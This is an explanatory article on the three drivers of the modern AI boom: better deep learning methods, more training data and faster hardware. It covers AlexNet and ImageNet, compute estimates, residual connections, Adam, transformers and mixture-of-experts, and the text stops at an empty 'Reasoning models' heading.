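# What drives the modern AI boom: better deep learning methods, more training data and faster hardware

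## What are the three drivers of the AI boom?

The AI boom is the period of rapid progress in artificial intelligence that began around 2012 and was still under way in late 2026. Most of the progress has come from deep learning, in which a large mathematical structure called a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers usually credit the boom to better deep learning methods, more training data, and faster and more plentiful computing hardware.

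Image recognition improved early, with a breakthrough in 2012 by a neural network named AlexNet. The best error rate in a well-known photograph-labelling contest fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people, according to the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016). By 2020 the AI company OpenAI had built GPT-3, a language model that could continue a news report or a poem from a short prompt. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Models now also write and run code, search the web and work with other models, abilities covered in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Progress has also sped up on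 the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. According to *Trends in AI* by the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training gained 6 points a year.

### How a neural network learns

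A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by the neurons in a brain. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes the result to the next. Every connection between units has a strength, and these strengths make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The National Science and Technology Council compared parameters to knobs on a box, whose settings determine which rule the box applies. Large language models can have more than a trillion parameters.

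Nobody could set that many by hand. To train a language model, developers cut a large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and start with random parameters. The computer then runs a loop:

1. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
2. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that really did come next and computes the loss, a measure of the error. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, so lower is better.
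3. The program works backwards through the layers and calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loop starts again with new text.

Each adjustment changes very little, so training takes many of them. A standard run in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had 250,000 rounds, and each round averaged the error over 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is just the next token. An image classifier can learn by the same loop, but people usually have to label each picture first.

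A network develops useful structure during training without anyone designing it. In an image network, the early layers learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these to detect faces or objects.

The training loop needs a method, data and computation. The method includes the architecture (how the units connect) and the rules for adjusting the parameters. The data are the examples, and the computation is the arithmetic done in every round of the loop. Hardware determines how much of that arithmetic a developer can afford. The three trends behind the boom are improvements in these inputs.

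### Measuring the computation

Researchers count the arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real-valued numbers. The total for training a model is its training compute. For a language model there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. Kaplan and colleagues get the 6 by counting the operations for each token. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

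Take Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

The rule is rough because it leaves out some smaller computations, including one that grows with the length of the passage. It must also be applied carefully to architectures that use only part of the network for each token. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing models whose training compute differs by factors of thousands.

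Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it did better on a large range of tests. So training compute measures how much calculation went into training a model, but two models with equal compute can still differ a good deal in quality.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve and the running time. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) did this for AlexNet, which had trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. It assumed that the chips ran at a third of their top speed and estimated about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations directly gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷. By either figure, Chinchilla used more than a million times as much training compute as AlexNet had ten years earlier.

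### Pre-training, post-training and inference

The first stage in making a language model is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This stage uses most of the training text and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it is awkward to use. Because it was trained to produce likely continuations of text, it may respond to a question with something other than an answer.

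Post-training turns the base model into one people can use. Developers may train it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred kind. A third method, reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the checker scores each one, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. This method produces reasoning models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a version in which the checker gives only +1 or −1.

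For reinforcement learning, developers need data in the form of tasks with reliable automatic scoring, known as RL environments, more than they need additional web pages. OpenAI already counted "interactive environments" as a form of data in 2018.

Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed and only the first step of the training loop runs, so each token takes about 2N FLOP instead of 6N. For Chinchilla, that is 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The model would have to process about 4.2 trillion tokens, three times its training data, before inference had used as much computation as training. A popular product can reach that point, and reasoning models reach it sooner because they may write out a long chain of intermediate steps before each answer. Developers use extra computation both to train these models to reason and to answer each question.

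### Software progress and effective compute

Better methods are harder to quantify than FLOP, so researchers often measure them by the computation they save. If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score and a new method needs half that, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) used this measure to compare improvements as different as a cleverer prompt and the ability to use a web browser.

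*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition: a new method has a gain of f(C) if training with C/f(C) FLOP matches the performance of the old method with C FLOP. The gain is a function of C because it can change with the size of the training run. In the paper's comparison with an older design called the LSTM, the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. A claim that one method is "ten times better" is therefore incomplete without the scale and the method it is compared with.

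Software progress means that reaching a given capability takes less training compute over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The compute required had halved about every 16 months.

The same gain also lets a developer train a better model with a fixed amount of compute. In the example above, a developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method gets a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one. The second figure is the effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

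Many researchers call software progress "algorithmic progress", which is a little misleading because cleaner or better-chosen data can also reduce the computation needed to reach a given score. The usual measurements do not separate the effect of better data from that of a better architecture. Epoch AI suspects that better data account for most of the measured gains. If so, software progress belongs to two of the three drivers, and only part of it comes from refinements, meaning changes to the architecture or the training method.

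Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, can also make training look more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. That is a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, but the usual count leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so a developer that already has the best model cannot expect the same gain.

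### Where the three-part account comes from

The idea that AI progress depends on methods, data and computing power predates today's language models. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council wrote that the current wave had begun around 2010, "driven by three factors that built upon each other". Large amounts of data from online business, social media, science and government provided raw material for much better learning methods, which relied on more powerful computers. OpenAI listed the same three factors in 2018 as algorithmic innovation, data and compute, and Hernandez and Brown opened their 2020 paper with that list.

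The best-known name for these three drivers, the "AI triad", comes from Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), written for policymakers and published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper summarizes the idea in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan's example was GPT-3. Its engineers collected almost a trillion words, filtered them heavily, and used powerful computers to train a network of 175 billion parameters on what was left. Buchanan noted that computer scientists had long used this three-part division.

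Listing three factors doesn't show how much each contributed. Computation tends to get the most attention, and Epoch AI may well be right that the story "is dominated by scale". But computation is also the easiest of the three to measure, as OpenAI pointed out in 2018, so it would probably feature heavily in accounts of AI progress even if it mattered somewhat less.

### Money, people and demand

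The list leaves out money, though the boom has taken a great deal of it, because money contributes mostly through the other inputs, above all computation. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year, and that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year as the year before. The product of these two figures is about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. The match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods, but it suggests that developers got most of the extra computation by spending more and a smaller share from cheaper performance. Money also buys data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, spend billions of dollars on it, including on RL environments.

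Skilled people matter for a similar reason. Researchers devise the refinements, and data workers clean the text, write example answers and judge the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as highly labour-intensive, although synthetic data, generated by a model or another program, now replace some of that work.

Demand from customers pays for much of this and also makes more chips available for training. In 2018 OpenAI observed that most neural-network computation already went to inference, so companies with many users could justify buying far more chips than they would for training alone, and could then use some of them for training. Developers also use feedback from users to make later improvements.

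The software around a finished model is harder to place among the three drivers. Developers can connect a model to a web browser, or have it produce many answers and pick the best, without another large training run. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques like these, along with others that involve fine-tuning, and estimated that most improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. For some, the equivalent increase was over twentyfold. Fine-tuning, where it was needed, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These techniques are better methods in a broad sense, but counting parameters, tokens and training FLOP would leave out nearly all of their effect.

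## Why did deep learning take off in 2012 and not earlier?

The basic method for training a neural network was old by 2012. Researchers had worked out backpropagation, the algorithm used for the backward pass through the layers, by the mid-1980s. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who rebuilt the network for *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022), believes it was the earliest real-world use of a network trained end to end with backpropagation. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square. After three days of training on a workstation, it misread 5% of the test digits.

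LeCun's network was convolutional. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image, and the same small grid of parameters, called a filter, is applied to every patch. A filter that detects vertical strokes can detect them anywhere in the image, and the network needs far fewer parameters than if each unit had a separate parameter for every pixel. AlexNet used the same basic design 23 years later.

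### Why most researchers had turned to other methods

Deep networks were hard to train. Backpropagation calculates the adjustment for an early layer by multiplying together factors from all the layers after it. If each layer shrinks the signal to a quarter, eight layers shrink it to about 1/65,000, and the early layers hardly learn. This vanishing gradient problem was part of the reason deep networks did not seem to work better than shallow ones, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010). Training a big network could also take weeks or months on an ordinary processor, so few people tried.

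Meanwhile, more complex methods kept beating plain neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. Many of them were variants of the support vector machine, which learns a boundary between categories with the widest possible margin on either side. Slow training was also a handicap because it limited how much data researchers could use. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, pointed to language modelling and spelling correction, where simple models had beaten newer and more complex ones just because researchers could train them on far more data.

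### A million labelled photographs

Researchers in object recognition had little data to work with. PASCAL VOC, the leading contest before ImageNet, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. The TinyImages collection had 80 million images, but they were only 32 pixels square, and perhaps 10–25% of them showed what the label said.

ImageNet was an attempt to build a dataset that was both large and accurate. Fei-Fei Li came up with the idea in 2006, according to VentureBeat's *10 years on, AI pioneers Hinton, LeCun, Li say deep learning revolution*. The 2009 paper *ImageNet*, by Deng, Dong and colleagues, describes how the team built it. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into a hierarchy of about 80,000 concepts, and queried several image search engines for each concept. Because the search engines limited the number of results, the team also added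 words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate images per concept, but most were wrong because only about 10% of image search results were accurate.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, then looked at sets of candidate images and marked the ones that showed the object. Some categories are harder than others, so at least ten people voted on each image in a first sample from each category. The team decided how many votes the remaining images needed based on how much those voters agreed. An image in the "Burmese cat" category might need five votes, far more than one in the "cat" category. When a separate group checked the results across 80 categories, 99.7% of the labels were right.

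By 2009 ImageNet had 3.2 million images, about 100 times as many as the small labelled sets then in common use. In 2010 the ImageNet team started an annual contest with 1,000 of its categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 2012 contest had 1,281,167 training images. Nobody could have assembled such a set in 1989, because it depended on billions of online photographs and a worldwide workforce that could label them cheaply.

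### Graphics chips

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are chips for drawing video games, but they also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Computing these sums for a whole layer and a batch of examples means multiplying one large table of numbers, or matrix, by another. No sum depends on any other, so hundreds of small processors can work on them at the same time. A GPU devotes far more of its circuitry to arithmetic than an ordinary processor, which uses much of its circuitry to manage memory and control the order of instructions. The card that Raina and colleagues used had 240 cores.

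Programming these chips was awkward until 2007, when the manufacturer Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for them. Before that, programmers had to express their calculations as drawing operations. A few groups had done this for neural networks, with modest gains in speed.

Even with CUDA, moving data onto the GPU was slow. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the roughly 20 milliseconds needed. They therefore kept all the parameters on the GPU throughout training and sent over the examples in large batches. They trained their networks on unlabelled images, and the GPU helped most with the big networks, which had been least practical before. It was 13 times as fast as a dual-core processor for the smallest network and 73 times as fast for the largest, which had 45 million parameters and got through a million examples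 in 29 minutes instead of 35 hours.

In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland revived plain backpropagation by running it on GPUs. They trained a network of 12 million parameters on MNIST, slightly distorting the images before each pass so that the network rarely saw the same one twice. It misread 0.35% of the test digits, a record low. Training took 114.5 hours, and they estimated that GPUs made it 40 times faster, so an ordinary processor would have needed about six months. They concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

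The group moved on to convolutional networks with *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), and won a contest for recognising traffic signs that year. Months before AlexNet, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) reported an error rate of 0.54% on the signs, about half the human rate. But traffic signs come in 43 standard designs, and the other tests in these papers used small images of digits, letters, toys or simple objects, so it was still unclear whether the approach would work on ordinary photographs of a thousand different things.

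### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with a neural network now called AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network, which had 60 million parameters and 650,000 units in eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional, starting with 96 filters that each covered 11 by 11 pixels. The last three were fully connected, meaning that each unit received input from every unit in the previous layer. The final layer gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

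The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580, a graphics card that gamers could buy for about $500, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split its units evenly between two cards that exchanged data only at certain layers. Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times and took five to six days.

Two techniques made a network of this size workable. The first, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), sped up training. Each unit in a network passes a weighted sum of its inputs, x, through a simple function. The usual choice had been tanh(x), which flattens out when x is far from zero. On the flat part, changing x barely changes the output, so training adjusts the unit's weights very little. The ReLU is max(0, x), which doesn't flatten out for positive x. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times as fast as the same network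 with tanh.

The other technique, dropout, dealt with overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. During training, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability 0.5, with a new random choice for every example. A unit can't rely on particular other units being active, so it has to learn something useful on its own. Using dropout in AlexNet's first two fully connected layers roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially. The team also trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph.

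The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a system's five best guesses.

| System, 2012 contest data | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up (several classifiers averaged) | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Five similar networks averaged | 16.4% |
| One network, pre-trained on all of ImageNet (15 million images) | 16.6% |
| Seven networks averaged, two of them pre-trained | 15.3% |

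AlexNet's usual headline error rate, 15.3%, combined seven networks and used a good deal of extra data. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the five-network result, 16.4%. The plainest comparison is between the single network and the runner-up, which were still 8 points apart. Progress in the year before had been much smaller, with the best published error on the 2010 contest's test images falling from 28.2% to 25.7%.

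Little in AlexNet was new on its own. Backpropagation, convolution, distorted training images, GPU training and the ReLU all came from earlier work, and Hinton's group had introduced dropout only months before. Krizhevsky and colleagues added a way of splitting a network across two GPUs and a step that rescales the outputs of neighbouring filters. They reported that each lowered top-5 error by 1.2 points, though they compared the split network with a smaller one. They also acknowledged that their architecture resembled the Swiss group's. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of that group, went further in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) and described the ImageNet winner as a variant of the group's own design. That is a fair description of the architecture, but nobody had previously trained such a large convolutional network on such a large set of labelled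 photographs.

### What if one input had been missing?

More data without deep learning seems not to have been enough. The 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests already offered more than a million labelled images, but the winners used older methods and their error rates stayed above 25%. In 2012 the runner-up, which also didn't use deep learning, had the same contest images as AlexNet and an error rate of 26.2%.

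Without ImageNet, the network would probably have been too big for its data. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels supplied roughly 12 million bits to fit 60 million parameters. Even with that much data, Krizhevsky and colleagues had to work to reduce overfitting. A dataset the size of PASCAL VOC would have supplied fewer than 100,000 bits. Deep learning would still have won contests on digits and traffic signs, as it had in 2011, but most researchers in the field had remained unconvinced after those wins.

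The clearest reason none of this happened in the 1990s is that computers were too slow. Karpathy's figures imply that training the 1989 network took about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. OpenAI put AlexNet's training at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about seven million times as much, which would have taken the 1989 workstation some 60,000 years. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that ordinary computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and that good GPU code added a factor of 50 to 100. Together, these gains made computation at least three to six million times faster, close to the increase AlexNet needed.

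Large networks could also be trained without GPUs. In 2012 another team used a large computer cluster to train one on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, as *Building high level features* describes. Without GPUs, a result like AlexNet's might have come somewhat later, and from an organisation that could afford a cluster. It would have been impractical for three people in Toronto, because at a 40-fold slowdown a training run of five to six days would have taken seven or eight months.

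The newer methods mattered too, but it is harder to say how much. If the sixfold speedup from ReLUs carried over to the full network, training with tanh would have taken about a month instead of a week. That would have been slow but possible, although Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks that way.

### Updating the 1989 network

Karpathy's reproduction of the 1989 network is useful because it changes methods and data separately. The original images are lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the same size and used the same number of them. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop. The rebuilt network misread 4.09% of test digits, compared with 5% in 1989. Karpathy then updated it step by step without making it bigger.

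| Version of the network | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| + modern loss function | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| + modern rule for adjusting parameters | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| + images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and ReLUs | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All the modern methods, more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

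Modern methods cut the error by about 60%, and seven times as much data cut it by about a third. But the biggest gain from any single method came from shifting the images, which gets more out of the same data. The new methods also nearly quadrupled the training time, so training on the 1989 workstation would have taken almost twelve days instead of three.

The extra data required labeling and much more training, but it did not require a larger model or slow down the trained network. A hundred passes through 50,000 images is about 30 times as much work as the original run, and would have taken roughly three months on the old workstation. With both improvements in place, Karpathy expected further large gains to need a bigger network, and therefore a more powerful computer.

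Recognizing digits is an easy task. A network with fewer than 10,000 parameters could hardly have learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, even with modern training methods. That required better methods, more data and faster hardware together. CUDA dates from 2007, ImageNet from 2009 and its contest from 2010, so a network like AlexNet could perhaps have appeared two years earlier, but probably not ten.

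The 2012 result can't show how much methods, data and hardware each contributed, because it needed all three. One success in image recognition also doesn't show that the same mix drove later progress. The contest kept the same 1.2 million training images after 2012, yet the winning error fell to 2.25% by 2017, so that improvement must have come mainly from better methods and more computation.

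## How did refinements to deep learning make models better?

AlexNet had eight layers, and the obvious way to improve it was to add more. But deeper networks were still hard to train, and for a few years adding layers could make a network worse. Several of the most important refinements between 2012 and 2015 dealt with this problem.

### Training deeper networks

The vanishing gradient problem depends partly on the size of the network's random starting weights. If they are slightly too small, the signal fades as it passes forward and backward through the layers, and if they are slightly too large, it grows out of control.

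Xavier initialisation, a common way to set a network's starting weights, gives each weight a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. This keeps the signal steady if each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. But a ReLU outputs zero whenever that sum is negative, which removes about half of the signal's power at each layer. According to the calculations in *On weight initialization in deep neural networks* (2017), a signal that starts with a power of 1 has a variance of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ at layer 22 and 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at layer 30.

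The fix is to double the variance of the initial weights to 2/n. With this change, a 30-layer network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) trained successfully, while the same network with Xavier initialisation didn't learn at all. However, the 30-layer network was still less accurate than a 14-layer one, with a top-5 error on ImageNet of 16.6% against 13.3%.

The benefit of good starting values fades as training changes the parameters. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a way to rescale signals inside the network throughout training. For each unit, the program takes the unit's values across the current batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another, which lets the network undo the change where that helps. This keeps signals at a sensible size, so developers can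 adjust the parameters by much more at each training step. An image classifier with batch normalization matched the original's accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalization worked because each layer no longer had to keep adapting to shifts in its inputs. But *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) found no link between the method's benefit and any reduction in those shifts. Normalization seems to help instead by making the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so a big step is less likely to overshoot.

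In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one, even on its own training images, so overfitting wasn't the cause. They also doubted that vanishing gradients were the cause, since batch normalization kept signals from vanishing in either direction through the network. The deeper network could have matched the trained 18-layer one by using the same 18 layers and having the other 16 copy their input, but training seemed to be bad at finding layers that copy.

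Their solution was to make copying the default. A shortcut, or residual connection, carries the input x around a small group of layers and adds it to the output:

y = F(x) + x

Here F is whatever the group of layers computes. If the best thing for the group to do is nothing, training only has to push F towards zero. The shortcut adds no parameters and almost no arithmetic, which makes the comparison a clean one:

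| Top-1 error on ImageNet | Plain network | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Without the shortcuts, a 34-layer network was less accurate than an 18-layer one. Adding them made the 34-layer network the more accurate of the two, though they hardly changed the accuracy at 18 layers. Kaiming He and his colleagues then trained a 152-layer network, which needed less arithmetic per image than an older 19-layer design. A combination of their networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest.

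### Choosing the size of each adjustment

The basic training loop adjusts each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly that parameter affects the loss. Gradients can differ enormously between parameters, so a step size small enough to be safe for parameters with the largest gradients may barely change the others.

Adam, the method that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed, gives each parameter its own step size. For every parameter θ, with current gradient g, the program keeps two running averages:

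m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

It then makes the adjustment θ ← θ − αm/√v, where α is a step size that the developer picks. (The full method also corrects for both averages starting at zero.) If a parameter's gradient holds steady at 0.01, m and √v both settle at 0.01, so the step is α, and it would also be α if the gradient held steady at 10. But if the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays close to zero and the parameter hardly moves, which is sensible when the gradient is mostly noise. The method needs extra memory because the program has to store two more numbers for every parameter.

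Adam was still one of the most commonly used optimisers in late 2025, according to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025). Its best-known recent alternative is Muon, which adjusts a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. According to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, developers of much larger Chinese models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. The gains from better optimisers are useful but not huge. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on small transformers, the choice of optimiser changed the training compute needed by less than a factor of two.

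### From LSTMs to the transformer

Until 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM goes through a text in order and keeps a running summary, which it updates with each token. The summary after token 500 depends on the summary after token 499, so a GPU with thousands of processors can't work on both at once. A detail from the first sentence also has to remain in the summary through hundreds of updates to affect how the model processes the last sentence.

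Researchers had already improved recurrent networks with attention, a way of looking back at earlier tokens directly. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. They called the result the transformer. Each token starts as a list of numbers, or vector, and an attention layer updates it as follows:

1. The layer multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what the token is looking for, the key what it can be matched on, and the value what it can pass along.
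2. To update a token, the layer compares its query with the key of every token it may use. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives one score per pair.
3. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to these weights.

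For a whole passage, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

In the sentence "The cup fell off the table and it broke", the query for "it" might score 16 against the key for "cup", 8 against the key for "table" and 0 against its own key. This example ignores the other words. In the original transformer d was 64, so the layer divides the scores by 8, the square root of 64, and gets 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the updated vector for "it" contains mostly information from "cup". This preference comes from the three matrices, which training adjusts like any other parameters, so nobody has to program it.

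Dividing by √d is another fix for vanishing gradients. If the entries of the vectors are independent with a variance of 1, a score is typically about √d in size before the division. Large scores push the softmax weights so close to 0 or 1 that small changes to the parameters have almost no effect, and learning slows down.

Attention can process all the tokens in a passage in parallel because no token's update within a layer depends on another token's update. The whole layer can be computed as a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very well. During training, the full text is available, so the model can predict every next token in a passage at once, with a mask that blocks each position from using later tokens. It still generates new text one token at a time. Attention also connects any two tokens in one step, however far apart they are in the passage. However, a passage of n tokens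 needs about n² attention scores, so doubling the length quadruples that part of the work.

A transformer layer runs several sets of attention, called heads, side by side, and then passes each token through a small ordinary network, the feed-forward block. Vaswani and colleagues also used the earlier refinements, putting a residual connection and a form of normalization around every block and training with Adam.

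"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on English-to-German translation using BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human translations. The smaller version scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training on eight GPUs. The best earlier result was 26.4, from several networks combined, which took about 23 times as much compute to train. Hernandez and Brown later calculated that the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 translation system to match its performance.

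No later change to the architecture seems to have mattered as much as replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues removed newer components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the components reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and different schedules for the step size made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. These experiments were small, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run.

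### Using only part of a large model

The feed-forward blocks hold much of a transformer's knowledge and most of its parameters, about two-thirds of those in each encoder layer in the original design. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much computation per token.

A mixture-of-experts model can have more parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token. It replaces a feed-forward block with many separate ones, called experts, and adds a small router that scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts run. With 64 experts and two running at a time, the layer stores 64 blocks' worth of parameters but does the arithmetic of only two, plus a little for the router. Here, the N in the formula C ≈ 6ND should count only the parameters that each token uses.

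Mixture-of-experts models are older than the transformer. Among the earlier translation systems that Vaswani and colleagues compared, one such model scored 26.0 and Google's standard system scored 24.6, and the mixture-of-experts model used slightly less training compute. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research of a twofold saving in compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the best recent versions save perhaps threefold. The design saves arithmetic but not memory, because the computer must keep every expert in memory in case the next token needs it.

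### Making bigger runs possible

Most of these gains so far seem to give the same result for less compute. Some refinements matter more because a large training run would fail or be impractical without them. Often one refinement does both. Batch normalization reduces the number of training steps, and when Hernandez and Brown removed it from one network that normally uses it and tried to train that network, it didn't learn at all.

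FlashAttention, for example, can speed up the training of language models by reducing memory transfers. A passage of 8,192 tokens produces a table of about 67 million attention scores for each head in each layer. In a straightforward program, the GPU writes this table to its main memory and reads it back, which can take longer than the calculation. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast local memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. The answer is the same and the number of useful operations hardly changes, so a count of FLOP would not show the improvement. In some setups, training ran three times as fast, according to Byrnes.

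Long passages also take up memory when a model generates text, because it has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens separately for each head. In 2019 researchers proposed sharing one set of keys and values among all the heads, which saves a lot of memory but makes the model somewhat worse. Later versions share them within groups of heads or compress them, and Byrnes thinks these recovered most of the lost quality. He considers the ability to handle long passages very important but couldn't find a good way to quantify it.

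This kind of engineering has a ceiling, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip's speed. An earlier version of the same essay by Byrnes put the gain at up to twentyfold. A commenter objected, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, that the share of peak speed achieved in large training runs had varied by less than a factor of two over six years. The commenter's view was that most of the work goes into stopping ever larger clusters from wasting time on communication. That seems right for big runs. If engineers get 10,000 chips to work as efficiently as 1,000 did before, the result appears in the statistics as more compute, although it required better methods, so the gain can easily be counted twice.

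### Reasoning models

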